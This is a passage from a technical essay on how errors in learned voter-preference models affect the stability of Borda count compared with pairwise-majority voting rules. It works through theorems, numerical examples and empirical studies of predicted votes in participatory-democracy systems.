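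Flips are absent at low φ partly because the design uses the same φ to control both the noise in the models and the disagreement among the voters. When φ is 0.3 and p is 1, the models are accurate and the voters nearly agree, so there are few close pairs to flip. A designer could easily face accurate models but divided voters.

Kahng and colleagues conclude that the error rate depends on the score gap and not on how the true profile was generated. This seems right for gaps of several points, but for the smallest gaps the profile makes a large difference. At φ = 0.4, the highest error rate was about 0.7% with p = 1, 17% with p = 0.7, and 40% with p = 0.5. At p = 0.5 the two opposing groups are equally large, so their preferences almost cancel and most alternatives have nearly the same score. The band with the smallest gaps then contains many pairs that are almost exactly tied, while at p =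 1 it contains more pairs that are nearly a point apart.

The error rates for close pairs also vary from run to run. Kahng's doctoral thesis, *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (2021), repeats the p = 1 plots with the same settings. Its highest error rate is about 3% at φ = 0.4 and 16% at φ = 0.5, compared with 0.7% and 10% in the original paper. The rates probably differ because the two runs used different random true profiles. Neither work reports how many profiles were drawn, but the thesis links to the code, so anyone can run it with more profiles.

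These experiments measure only Borda count, so they can't show that it is more stable than other rules. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) compares several rules, but with a different kind of noise. Every voter starts with a ranking drawn uniformly at random. Each ballot is then corrupted with some probability, meaning that a new random ranking replaces it. The table shows how often the winner changed.

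| Rule | 3 candidates, 1% corrupted | 3 candidates, 10% corrupted | 4 candidates, 1% corrupted | 4 candidates, 10% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda count | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

Borda count is clearly more stable than Copeland's method but beats Kemeny's rule by less than two percentage points. Plurality is at least as stable as Borda count in all four columns. A designer who cared only about stability under this noise would have no reason to use full rankings.

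Heilman therefore restricts the comparison to rules that never elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate head-to-head. This excludes plurality but not Borda count. He conjectures that Borda count is the most stable of the remaining rules, provided that no voter has much influence and every candidate is equally likely to win. The conjecture would follow from an older one about plurality that remains open. He has proved it only for three candidates when the corrupted votes are almost independent of the original ones. His informal explanation is that random errors have more chances to change the outcome under a rule with many conditions, and Borda count has few.

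Heilman's setting still differs from virtual democracy. It treats every ranking as equally likely, so the voters have no clear collective preference to preserve, and most elections are close. His figures therefore mostly measure how rules handle near-ties, and they cover only the winner.

### When more voters make it worse

Under Mallows noise, random errors do not always average out, so Borda count can misorder a close pair however many voters there are. This happens in an example with four alternatives and φ = ½.

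Suppose 50.5% of the voters rank the alternatives x, y, a, b and the other 49.5% rank them a, y, x, b. On the true profile, x gets 3 points from each voter in the first group and 1 from each voter in the second, an average of 2.01. Everyone ranks y second, so it averages 2.00, and Borda count puts x ahead of y by 0.01 points.

The next table shows how many points an alternative can expect from a predicted ballot, given its position on the true one.

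| True position | Borda points | Expected points from the predicted ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.267 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.762 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.238 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.733 |

On the predicted profile, x's expected score is 0.505 × 2.267 + 0.495 × 1.238 = 1.758 points and y's is 1.762, so their order reverses. With 200 voters, the random scatter is much larger than this difference, and x and y are about equally likely to come out ahead. As the number of voters grows, the scatter shrinks but the difference between the expected scores stays the same. The probability of a flip reaches 95% at about 365,000 voters and approaches certainty beyond that.

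An alternative at the top of a ballot can only fall and one at the bottom can only rise, so noise pulls scores towards the middle. A proportional pull would preserve the ranking, but in the table the step from second to third place is 0.524 points, while the steps at either end are 0.505. Rescaled to run from 0 to 3, the expected points are 3, 2.012, 0.988 and 0. In expectation, Borda count on the predicted profile is therefore a slightly different scoring rule on the true profile, which gives a little more to second place and a little less to third. This is enough to favour y, which everyone ranks second, over x, which some rank first and others third. Adding voters makes the outcome of this rule more certain but doesn't remove its difference from Borda count.

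Every pairwise majority in this example keeps its direction. The share of voters who rank x above y falls from 50.5% to an expected 50.17%. Candidate x beats a with 50.26%, y beats a with 50.17%, and all three beat b. With enough voters, Copeland's method and Kemeny's rule will therefore return x, y, a, b on both profiles, while Borda count flips x and y. The example doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the theorem requires a gap far larger than 0.01, but it shows that Borda count is not always more stable than pairwise-majority rules.

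The example also matters little in itself, because Borda count flips x and y this way only when the first group makes up between 50% and about 50.9% of the voters. The true scores of x and y then differ by less than 0.02 points. In general, Mallows noise changes an alternative's expected score by at most φ/(1 − φ) points, which is the average number of places it lowers a voter's favourite in a long list. With enough voters, Borda count therefore keeps the order of any two alternatives whose true scores differ by more than 2φ/(1 − φ) points, or 2 points when φ = ½.

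For φ = 0.954 it is 41 points, and the bias could affect real decisions. Suppose half the voters rank a food pantry first out of 380 because it is close by, and the other half rank it 200th. Every voter ranks a shelter 105th. The pantry's average position is 100.5, so it leads the shelter by 4.5 points. On the predicted ballots, the pantry falls to about 22nd for the voters who had it first and stays around 200th for the others. Its expected average position is then 110.9, while the shelter's is 105.7. With 100 equally weighted voters, Borda count would put the shelter ahead roughly 85% of the time.

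Noisy models therefore disadvantage recipients that some voters love and others don't, relative to recipients that everyone finds acceptable. If the models are more reliable at the top of the list than Mallows noise implies, the favourite falls less and the disadvantage is smaller, which is another reason to measure accuracy there separately. The disadvantage also affects which kinds of recipient get food, so a designer can't treat it as random error.

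The bias depends on the type of noise. In Heilman's model, a corrupted ballot gives every candidate the same expected score, so noise pulls all the average scores towards the middle in the same proportion. With enough voters, Borda count then preserves every ordering, however small the gap between average scores. Under Mallows noise, the size of the pull depends on a candidate's position on each ballot, so the order can change.

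### Other scoring rules

Borda count is a positional scoring rule, meaning it gives a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. Kahng and colleagues remark, without proving it, that Theorem 1 should extend to any such rule in which each position earns strictly more points than the next. They concentrate on Borda count because it is practical and easy to explain. In the food system, a dispatcher can click on a recommended recipient to see its average position in each group's predicted rankings. These averages and the groups' weights determine the recipient's Borda score.

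Much of the proof also applies to other rules that assign points by position. The proof limits how many places an alternative can move, and under Borda count each place changes its score by one point. Under another such rule, each place changes the score by at most the largest difference in points between neighbouring positions, so the required gap is the Borda gap multiplied by that difference.

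This argument is useful for rules whose points fall in fairly even steps, because the required gap is still a small part of the whole range. But suppose a rule adds a 100-point bonus for first place to Borda count. Its largest step is then 101 points, and with 100 voters and φ = 0.9, the required gap rises from 25 points to more than 2,500. The whole range for 380 recipients is only 479 points, so the argument guarantees nothing for this rule, even though its points are strictly decreasing, as the remark by Kahng and colleagues requires.

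A strict decrease is therefore probably too weak a condition for a practical guarantee. The rule also needs to avoid giving any single position too much weight, because a noisy model often gets the exact position wrong. At φ = 0.9, the model would put a voter's true favourite first only about 10% of the time, so a rule with a large bonus for first place would usually give that bonus to the wrong candidate. Under Borda count, the favourite loses one point for each place it falls.

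## Why Copeland, Kemeny and other pairwise-majority rules can flip

If a model swaps two adjacent candidates on a ballot, Borda count takes one point from the higher and gives one to the lower. In a head-to-head contest between them, the same mistake moves a whole vote from one to the other, just as confusing the voter's favourite with her least favourite would. Copeland's method, Kemeny's rule and the other pairwise-majority consistent (PMC) rules depend on these contests. A narrow majority will sometimes reverse by chance, but Kahng and colleagues prove that under Mallows noise a clear majority can reverse too, and that more voters make the reversal more certain.

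### The theorem

Their Theorem 2 applies to every noise level φ between 0 and 1, any number of alternatives from three upwards, and any failure probability δ, however small. Once the number of voters is large enough, there is always a true profile with the following properties:

- Every pairwise contest has a strict winner and there is no cycle.
- The winning margin in every contest is a fixed share of the electorate, so the contests don't become near-ties as voters are added.
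- With probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted profile also has no cycle, but its majority ordering is different.

The two profiles have different majority orderings. Every PMC rule must return the majority ordering of each profile, so it flips at least one pair.

The profile that proves this has two groups of voters. The larger group ranks A first, then B, then the other candidates in some fixed order. The smaller group has the same ranking except that A is last. The five-voter example from the beginning is one such profile, with three voters ranking A, B, C and two ranking B, C, A.

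### Three alternatives, worked through

With three alternatives and φ = ½, the formula in the proof puts 5/9 of the voters in the first camp (A, B, C) and 4/9 in the second (B, C, A). At this noise level, a model misorders a voter's adjacent choices with probability 1/3 and their first and third choices with probability 5/21, or 23.8%.

On the true profile, A beats B with 55.56% of the vote. The first camp ranks A directly above B, so a third of its models wrongly rank B higher, and A loses 18.52% of the total vote. The second camp ranks B two places above A, and 23.8% of its models wrongly rank A higher, so A gains only 10.58%. A's expected share is therefore 55.56 − 18.52 + 10.58 = 47.62%, and B beats A.

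| Contest | True share | Expected share on the predicted profile |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55.6% | 47.6% |
| A over C | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| B over C | 100% | 66.7% |

The true majority ordering is A, B, C, and the predicted one is B, A, C. Copeland's method, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs, and the Slater and Schulze rules all change their output from the first ordering to the second.

The expected shares describe a very large electorate. In a smaller one, random variation sometimes keeps A ahead of B. The majority between them reverses about 94% of the time with 900 voters and about 99% of the time with 2,000.

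### Why the errors don't cancel

It's tempting to think that random errors could never do this, since every model is right more often than wrong. That would be true if all the models had the same error rate. Suppose a share a of the voters prefer A to B, and every model gets this pair wrong with probability q. A's expected share on the predicted profile is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = ½ + (1 − 2q)(a − ½).

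If q is below ½, then 1 − 2q is positive, so the expected share is above ½ whenever a is, though the majority is smaller.

In the two-camp profile the error rates are not equal. If A's supporters have error rate q₁ and B's have q₂, the expected majority reverses when

a(½ − q₁) < (1 − a)(½ − q₂).

Noise therefore in effect weights each voter by ½ minus her model's error rate. In the example, each voter in the first camp has a weight of 0.167 and each voter in the second has 0.262. Five voters in the first camp total 0.83 and four in the second total 1.05, so the smaller camp wins. The minority can win only if its models are more reliable on the pair than the majority's. Under Mallows noise, that means the minority ranks the two alternatives further apart.

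Borda count also gives more influence to voters who rank two alternatives far apart, but does so by design. When the models are very noisy, pairwise-majority rules closely resemble it. As φ approaches 1, the weight of a voter who ranks the alternatives d places apart becomes proportional to d + ½, so the expected winner of the contest depends on the gap in Borda scores plus half the majority margin (the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B). With poor enough models, someone who chose Copeland's method so that each voter would count equally in every contest would get something nearer to Borda count.

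### How large a majority can reverse

Setting the two sides of the inequality equal gives the largest majority for A over B that noise can reverse in the two-camp profile. At φ = ½ with three alternatives, this limit is 61.1%. The 55.6% majority in the example and the 60% majority in the five-voter example are both below it. The next table gives the limit for other cases, assuming enough voters that random scatter is negligible.

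| φ | 3 alternatives | 12 alternatives | 380 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 54.5% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 0.954 | 62.5% | 88.4% | 97.7% |

The models in the first row get 90% of neighbouring pairs right, and only fairly narrow majorities are at risk. This makes the theorem's "for every φ" less alarming, because with good models the vulnerable margins are a small, though fixed, share of the electorate.

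The limit rises with the length of the list because the second camp ranks A last. A longer list puts A further from B on those ballots, so a model is less likely to put the two in the wrong order. A and B remain neighbours on the first camp's ballots, so the models of those voters get their order wrong as often as before. The limit can't exceed (1 + φ)/2 however long the list is.

The bottom right cell matters most for the food system, which has 380 recipients and an estimated φ of 0.954. Suppose 16 of 23 equally weighted voters rank a food pantry first and a shelter second. The other seven put the pantry last but otherwise rank the recipients in the same order. The pantry beats the shelter by 16 votes to 7. But the models of the 16 order adjacent recipients correctly only 51% of the time, while the models of the seven almost never put the pantry ahead. As a result, the shelter wins the predicted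 contest about 95% of the time.

On average, the pantry also loses to the recipients that the 16 voters rank just below the shelter, because these voters' models reliably rank the pantry above another recipient only when the two are about 30 places apart. In a large electorate with the same split, every PMC rule would rank the pantry first on the true profile and about 30th on the predicted one, far too low for a shortlist of twelve.

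Borda count would rank the pantry 116th on the true profile and about 124th on the predicted one, so the pantry misses the shortlist either way. Borda also flips a few pairs, but only pairs whose scores differ by less than about eight points out of a possible 379. Stability doesn't settle whether a community should want a rule that leaves out the favourite of 16 voters in 23.

### Why the noise doesn't create a cycle

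If noise merely produced a cycle, the PMC rules could resolve it in different ways, and some might still return the original order. Kahng and colleagues therefore also have to show that the predicted majorities form an ordering. They call this step nontrivial, because A could in principle beat one alternative while losing to a lower-ranked one.

All the voters agree on the order of the alternatives other than A. Each model ranks any two neighbours in that order correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is more than half. Since the error rate is the same for every voter, with enough voters the majorities between these alternatives keep their direction, so B and the rest stay in their true order.

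The first camp ranks A at the top, and the lower an alternative is in the order, the less often a model wrongly puts it above A. The second camp ranks A at the bottom, so lower alternatives are closer to A, and a model wrongly puts A above them more often. In both camps, A's expected vote is therefore higher against opponents lower in the order. A loses to the alternatives above a certain point and beats all those below it, so there is no cycle.

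The rest of the proof shows that random scatter rarely disturbs this pattern. A's expected votes against successive opponents differ by a fixed share of the electorate, while the scatter grows only with the square root of the number of voters, n. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent votes is likely to stray from its mean, implies that the probability of each possible failure falls exponentially as n grows. For instance, the chance that A keeps its majority over B is at most exp(−2ε²n), where ε is the amount by which A's expected share falls short of ½. In the worked example ε is 0.024, so this bound falls below 1% at about 4,100 voters, twice as many as the direct calculation requires.

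### Borda count on the same profile

With nine voters split five to four, Borda count gives B 13 points, A 10 and C 4. After noise at φ = ½, the expected scores are 10.7, 9.4 and 6.9. Borda count is stable here because it ranks them B, A, C both times, but it puts B first even though five of the nine voters prefer A to B. The PMC rules choose A on the true profile but switch to B, A, C on the predicted one.

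Borda count does particularly well with three alternatives. Mallows noise treats the top and bottom of a ballot symmetrically, so the second of three alternatives keeps its expected score of exactly 1 point. The top alternative's expected score falls by the same amount as the bottom one's rises. All score gaps therefore shrink by the same factor, to 3/7 of their size when φ = ½. With enough voters, Borda count never flips a pair of three alternatives unless their true scores are equal. It can flip a near-tie in a large electorate only when there are at least four alternatives.

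In smaller electorates, the comparison depends on the profile. The next table gives approximate chances that A and B flip with 100 voters and φ = ½.

| Voters in the two camps | PMC rules' true order | Borda count's true order | Majority between A and B reverses | Borda count flips A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | A ahead | B ahead | 68% | 11% |
| 65 and 35 | A ahead | B ahead | 32% | 42% |

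Moving ten voters into the first camp makes the majority result safer than the Borda result. With 65 voters in that camp, A's majority is above the 61.1% limit, while B leads the Borda count by only 135 points to 130. The choice of profile can therefore make either rule look less stable.

### What the two theorems can and can't settle

Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their results for Borda count and for PMC rules aren't directly comparable. Theorem 1 requires a large gap in Borda scores, the majorities in Theorem 2 are large, and there is no fixed way to convert between points and votes. They still conclude that the margin Borda count uses is inherently more robust to noise.

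They also point out that Theorem 2 holds at a fixed, moderate φ, while Theorem 1 still holds when κ is large and φ is therefore close to 1. This strengthens the contrast, because majorities can fail under mild noise while sufficiently large Borda gaps survive severe noise.

Theorem 1 also applies to every profile in which two alternatives are far enough apart, while Theorem 2 shows only that some bad profiles exist. A rule could fail on a contrived profile without ever failing in practice. A fairer comparison would measure how large a majority must be for estimation error not to reverse it on any profile.

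Under Mallows noise, a model orders any pair of alternatives correctly with probability at least 1/(1 + φ), and this minimum applies when the two are adjacent in the voter's true ranking. If a share a of the voters prefer A to B, the expected share of models that prefer A is at least a/(1 + φ), even if none of the other voters' models wrongly prefer A. So any majority above (1 + φ)/2 survives when there are enough voters. PMC rules therefore have a guarantee of the same form as the one for Borda count, under which a gap of more than 2φ/(1 − φ) points is safe in a large electorate.

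At φ = ½, the safe majority is 75% and the safe Borda gap is 2 points. In a list of 380, this is a much easier condition for Borda count to meet. At φ = 0.954, the safe gap is 41 points, about 11% of the maximum, and the safe majority is 97.7%. With 23 equally weighted voters, only a unanimous preference exceeds 97.7%, since 22 out of 23 is 95.7%. (Even unanimity wouldn't be much use if all 23 ranked the two recipients as neighbours, because 23 votes at 51% accuracy are nearly a coin toss.)

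Points and votes are different units, so this doesn't prove that Borda count flips fewer pairs on any particular profile. But in a long list, many pairs can be safe under Borda count, and almost none can be under PMC rules. This seems a better argument for Borda count in the food system than Theorem 2 alone.

The counterexamples in Theorem 2 fill a whole region of profiles. Flanigan and colleagues distinguish this kind from counterexamples on thin boundaries, where a little noise in the votes will almost always move the profile off the boundary. At φ = ½ with three alternatives, every split from just above 50% to 61.1% produces the flip, and for splits well inside that range a few voters with other rankings make no difference. Real preferences therefore don't have to match one exact profile to produce the flip, though they may be nowhere near the region.

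### Why recovering a single true ranking is easier

In Condorcet's problem, votes are noisy estimates of a single true ranking. When the noise follows a Mallows model, pairwise-majority consistent (PMC) rules need few votes to recover that ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that Kemeny's rule, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest votes of any rule.

At φ = ½, about 285 votes are enough for a 99% probability that all 72,010 pairwise majorities among 380 alternatives are correct. Doubling the number of alternatives adds only about 25 votes. Plurality needs a number of votes that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives, because those near the bottom almost never come first, which leaves too few first-place votes to rank them. For Borda count, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a number growing slightly faster than the square of the number of alternatives is enough,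 though it may need fewer.

Their proof for PMC rules works because there is only one true ranking. If A is above B in it, the distance between them is the same for every voter, so every vote has the same chance of getting the pair wrong, and that chance is always below one half. The expected margin for A is at least (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) of the votes, so a moderate number of votes makes the majority reliable.

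When each voter has her own true ranking, this argument fails in two places. The true majority may be 55% rather than 100%, so fewer errors are needed to reverse it, and the two sides may place the pair different distances apart in their rankings, so their error rates differ. Disagreement alone does not reverse a large electorate's majority. For example, if one camp's ranking were the exact reverse of the other's, every pair would be equally far apart in both, so the error rates would be equal and every majority would keep its direction in expectation.

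### How common the dangerous profiles are

No one seems to have measured how often PMC rules flip pairs on realistic profiles in which voters disagree and their models contain error. Several studies measure something close, but they mostly leave out the unequal distances that cause the flips.

The most relevant simulations are in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, which, like Kahng and colleagues, applies Mallows noise centered on each voter's own ranking. It measures how much noise is needed before the original winner wins less than half the time. Copeland's method does well in these simulations, which at first seems to contradict Theorem 2.

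The simulated voters either scatter around one common order or divide into two groups with opposite orders. When they scatter around a common order, voters who disagree with the majority about a pair mostly rank the two candidates close together. Estimation error is then more likely to change the minority's votes than the majority's, so the majority tends to hold. When the groups have opposite orders, both sides rank the two candidates about equally far apart. Neither design is likely to produce a majority that ranks two candidates close together and a minority that ranks them far apart.

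The same paper does contain an election with this shape, in which 50 voters rank a first and b second, while 49 rank b first and a last. The paper uses it to show that b, a "hidden" contender, can easily overtake the winner under plurality and under Bucklin, a rule based on how far down the ballots you must go before a candidate has majority support. It suggests that rules that use the whole ballot, such as Copeland's method, avoid this problem. But with ten candidates and φ = ½, a would on average rank above b on only about 34 of the 99 ballots, so b would almost certainly overtake a under Copeland's method too.

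The closest evidence for a system that produces a shortlist is in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017), which counts how many random swaps in the votes it takes to change a committee (a group of winners of fixed size). The votes come from three kinds of simulated election and a survey of real preferences over sushi. Choosing the candidates with the highest Borda scores gives the most robust committees, followed by choosing those with the highest Copeland scores. This favours Borda, but random swaps are not the same as errors in voter models, and the measure treats one changed member the same as a completely different committee.

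Heilman also finds Borda count more stable than several PMC rules, but his noise can't cause the reversal in Theorem 2. Every ballot has the same chance of being replaced by a random one, so every voter has the same error rate on every pair, and majorities keep their direction in expectation. The PMC rules still differ from one another in his results because of ties and cycles. With three candidates and 1% of ballots corrupted, the ranked pairs winner changes 9.6% of the time, a rate between those of Kemeny's rule and Copeland's method.

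A rough calculation suggests that majorities are more fragile than Borda gaps even without specially chosen camps. Suppose each voter's true ranking of 380 recipients is completely random and φ is again 0.954. In a large electorate, noise then reverses about 20% of the pairwise majorities but only about 10% of the orderings by Borda score. Adding voters doesn't lower either figure, because with random preferences the contests get closer as the errors average out. Majorities flip more often because most errors involve alternatives that are close together on the ballot, and each error changes a full vote in the head-to-head contest but only a few Borda points. Real voters agree much more than this, so both figures are probably too high for a real system.

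Splitting the voters into groups and comparing the results won't reveal this problem. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the voters at random into two halves, applying each candidate rule to both, and choosing the rule whose two rankings agree best. This is a sensible way to see how much an outcome depends on who happened to take part. But in a large electorate with Theorem 2's profile, Copeland's method would give B, A, C on both halves of the predicted profile and look perfectly consistent, even though the voters' true rankings would give A, B, C.

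The pairs to look for are those that most voters consider almost equal but a sizeable minority considers very different. With food donations, most voters could easily have a slight preference for a nearby pantry over a shelter, while those who care mainly about poverty rank the pantry far below the shelter. The predicted profile gives some indication of how common such pairs are, because the models predict fairly reliably which alternatives a voter ranks far apart, but it can't show directly which majorities have already reversed.

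## When many voters' models err in the same way

The guarantees for Borda count and for large majorities assume that voters' models err independently. Errors that point the same way in many voters' models do not average out. If most of the models underrate the same food pantry, adding voters whose models share that error only makes the mistake more certain.

### Where shared errors come from

One source of shared error is a feature missing from every model. Suppose all the voters care whether a recipient has cold storage, which isn't one of the food system's seven features. Every model then underrates the recipients that have it. Testing the models on more comparisons wouldn't reveal the error, because participants saw only the seven features, and a model could predict all their answers correctly while still underrating a real recipient with cold storage.

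The form of the utility function can also be wrong for many voters at once. The food system's linear model, for example, can't represent a preference for medium-sized organisations. Suppose a voter's utility from size follows a parabola, rising from 0 for the smallest organisations to 1 for medium-sized ones and falling back to 0 for the largest. If sizes are evenly spread, the best-fitting straight line is flat at 2/3. Her estimated utility is then 1/3 too low for medium-sized organisations and 2/3 too high for the smallest and largest. The model makes the same errors for every voter who shares her preference, however many comparisons they answer.

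When each person has given few answers, a designer may pull the estimates of each voter's preferences towards the group average. Polis, a platform for large online consultations, goes further and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that proposition before sorting participants into opinion groups (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*).

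For example, suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility and the other 40 prefer B by 3 units. The average preference is 0.6 units in favour of B. If each estimate is one third the voter's own preference and two thirds the group average, the 60 voters who prefer A are each estimated to prefer B by about 0.07 units, and B wins unanimously instead of losing 60 to 40. The errors cancel exactly in the group's total utility, but Borda count and majority contests don't add up utilities, so the cancellation doesn't correct their results.

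Using one language model to predict everybody creates shared error too. Even if the prompt describes each person differently, a general leaning in the model towards transport projects can affect all the predicted ballots. Statistical models that learn from everyone's answers together have a similar weakness. Many learn a single set of numbers to describe each proposal, and an error in those numbers affects everyone's predicted vote on it. The food system fits each person's model separately, so it avoids these problems and the pull towards the average, but its models can still lack a feature or use the wrong utility function.

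### Why averaging fails

Suppose each model estimates how many places apart two recipients are in its voter's ranking, and its error has a standard deviation of 5 places. If the errors are independent, their average over 100 voters has a standard deviation of only 0.5. More generally, if σ is the standard deviation for one model and ρ the correlation between any two models' errors, the standard deviation of the average over n voters is

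σ √(1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their average over 100 voters is about 1.65, more than three times what it would be if the errors were independent. A correlation of 0.1 arises if each model's error is the sum of a common part with a standard deviation of 1.58 and a private part with a standard deviation of 4.74. Averaging shrinks the private part but not the common part.

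| Voters | Independent errors | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.87 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.65 | 2.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 2.74 |

If the true score gap is 2 points and the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a flip with 100 voters is about 1 in 30,000 when their errors are independent. When the correlation between voters' errors is 0.1, the chance is 11%, and with 10,000 voters it is still 10%. At that correlation, no electorate can be more reliable than ten voters with independent errors.

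With the φ of 0.954 estimated earlier for the food system, the error in the distance between two recipients in the middle of the list has a standard deviation of roughly 54 places. Averaging over 23 equally weighted voters reduces the standard deviation to about 11 places if their errors are independent, and to about 20 if the errors have a correlation of 0.1.

Theorem 1 requires independent errors, but it could still be useful if the designer knew a limit on the shared error. Suppose the shared error first shifts the voters' rankings, reducing the gap between two recipients by at most b points, and independent Mallows noise then acts on the shifted rankings. The guarantee holds if the original gap is b points larger than the theorem requires. However, the designer can't determine b from pairwise accuracy.

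Shared error also means that choosing the most accurate model for each individual could give a worse vote. Adding squared terms, which Lee and colleagues tried and rejected, probably makes each model noisier, but that noise would be largely independent across voters, whereas the error from using a straight line is shared. Suppose a linear model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 places and a correlation of 0.1 between voters, while a more flexible model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 places but are independent. The flexible model is less accurate for each individual, but when errors are averaged over 100 voters, the standard deviation is 0.6 places, compared with 1.65 for the linear model.

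Borda count has no general advantage over pairwise-majority rules against shared error. Suppose every model places A ten places too low relative to B. If all the voters rank A five places above B, both kinds of rule flip the pair, despite the unanimous preference. When voters disagree about the distance, the result can go either way:

- If 60 of 100 voters rank A five places above B and 40 rank it 100 places above, Borda count keeps A ahead, but the majority switches to B.
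- If 60 voters rank A 15 places above B and 40 rank B 20 places above A, the majority stays with A, but Borda count switches to B.

### Predicted votes in fourteen consultations

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a good digital representative as one that leads to a collective outcome equivalent to the one reached with the person it represents. They argue that requiring an exact copy of the person is too strict, because some differences in behaviour never affect the outcome. Checking each response separately is too weak, because small errors can compound over a decision's several steps.

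Models with the same accuracy on individual votes can differ in how well they predict the overall result. Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal and the models get 20 of the votes wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. The predicted approval rate is exactly right if ten of the errors are false approvals and ten are false rejections, but it is 20 points too low if all 20 are false rejections.

Lequeu and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice. They used 14 public consultations, seven from Polis, three from a similar platform called Remesh and four from Make.org. The topics included Seattle's minimum wage, Uber's regulation in Taiwan, American campus protests and the future of Europe. Each consultation had between 126 and 54,421 participants. Participants could propose ideas and vote on other people's, but nobody could read them all. In the largest consultation, the average participant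 voted on about 16 of 4,366 propositions. The models predicted the missing votes.

They compared several families of models:

- Collaborative filtering predicts a person's vote from people who voted similarly, or from propositions that attracted similar votes.
- Nearest-neighbour models copy the person's vote on the proposition with the most similar text.
- Factorization machines learn a list of numbers for each person and each proposition, and combine the two lists to predict the vote. One variant, STUMP, also uses the proposition's text.
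- SBGCL, a graph neural network, treats votes as positive or negative links between people and propositions.
- A language model, Qwen3-8B, sees a person's other votes and predicts the missing one. Lequeu and colleagues tested it on only three consultations, because the largest one would have needed 250 million predictions.

They randomly assigned 70% of the known votes to training, 15% to tuning and 15% to testing. They measured individual accuracy by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of approvals and the share of rejections that a model predicts correctly. They tested how well balanced accuracy tracked three measures of the collective result. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in each measure that balanced accuracy accounts for, across all combinations of model and consultation for which the measure was available.

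| What the predicted votes should preserve | Measure | R² with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | Share of propositions whose approval rate, after filling in the missing votes, lies within the 95% confidence interval from the actual votes | 0.05 |
| Approval within groups | Largest error in any group's approval of a proposition, averaged over propositions (political groups) | 0.13 |
| Communities | How far people who voted alike still form the same clusters after the missing votes are filled in | 0.14 |

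Individual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to all three. SBGCL was the most accurate model overall but ranked only fifth on approval rates and communities and sixth on approval within groups. Collaborative filtering was also accurate but did worst on almost all the measures of distortion and fairness. STUMP offered the best compromise, with slightly lower accuracy than SBGCL and much less distortion.

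No model produced statistically credible approval rates for more than 95% of the propositions in any of the consultations. A perfect model would score around 95%, sometimes a little above and sometimes a little below, because a 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20. The failure of every model to exceed 95% on any of the 14 datasets is therefore a bad sign. However, the intervals are calculated as if the people who voted on a proposition were a random sample of participants. If the platform showed some propositions mainly to people likely to support them, a model that corrected for this could estimate the approval rate correctly and still fall outside the interval.

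The results for groups are harder to interpret. Even the best model's estimate of approval in the worst-predicted group was off by an average of 21.7 percentage points, which Lequeu and colleagues consider too high for a democratic process. But they calculated this error from held-out votes in three consultations, and in two of these the average proposition had only about six votes in total. With so few votes, even independent errors often fail to cancel out.

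Independent errors can also distort approval rates in large groups. If each predicted vote has a 20% chance of being wrong, a true approval rate of 80% becomes 68%, because more approvals are mistaken for rejections than the reverse. The distortions that Lequeu and colleagues found therefore show that errors don't cancel in collective results, but not how much of the distortion comes from correlation between people's errors.

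Measuring whether a model is equally accurate for every group doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Lequeu and colleagues, one group supports the first of two propositions and opposes the second, while another group does the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both propositions in both groups is equally accurate for each group, but it erases their disagreement.

Lequeu and colleagues also tested whether more votes per person would help, using the three consultations with demographic data. They gave the models 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all of a participant's available votes. With more votes, balanced accuracy and the measure for approval within groups improved. The measures for overall approval rates, communities and equality of error rates across demographic groups hardly changed. They conclude that some of the failures come from the structure of the models and not from a lack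 of data. One would expect this if the errors came from a shared part of the model.

The same paper cites Konya and colleagues (2022), who introduced STUMP and found that accuracy stopped improving above five votes per person. Lequeu and colleagues found gains in balanced accuracy beyond five votes, so the point at which more data seems to stop helping depends partly on the measure.

All of these votes approve or reject a single proposition, without ranking it against others. They can show whether errors cancel across people, but not whether the Borda count withstands shared error better than Kemeny's rule.

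### Delegates that learn from each voter

Learned models do better when each one comes from a single person's record and has the right form. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 20 voters who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. When a voter was absent, a delegate trained on her past approvals voted in her place.

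Most of the voting rules tested give more influence to people who have lost earlier votes. This balancing fails if absent voters are counted as approving nothing. When delegates voted in their place, the longest losing streaks and the inequality of influence between voters stayed close to their values under full turnout until voters missed more than half the rounds. Past that point, the delegates had too few real votes to learn from.

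The difference from full turnout also narrowed with more voters, as it would if the delegates' errors were independent. Shah and colleagues suggest another explanation, that absences are spread more evenly in a larger group.

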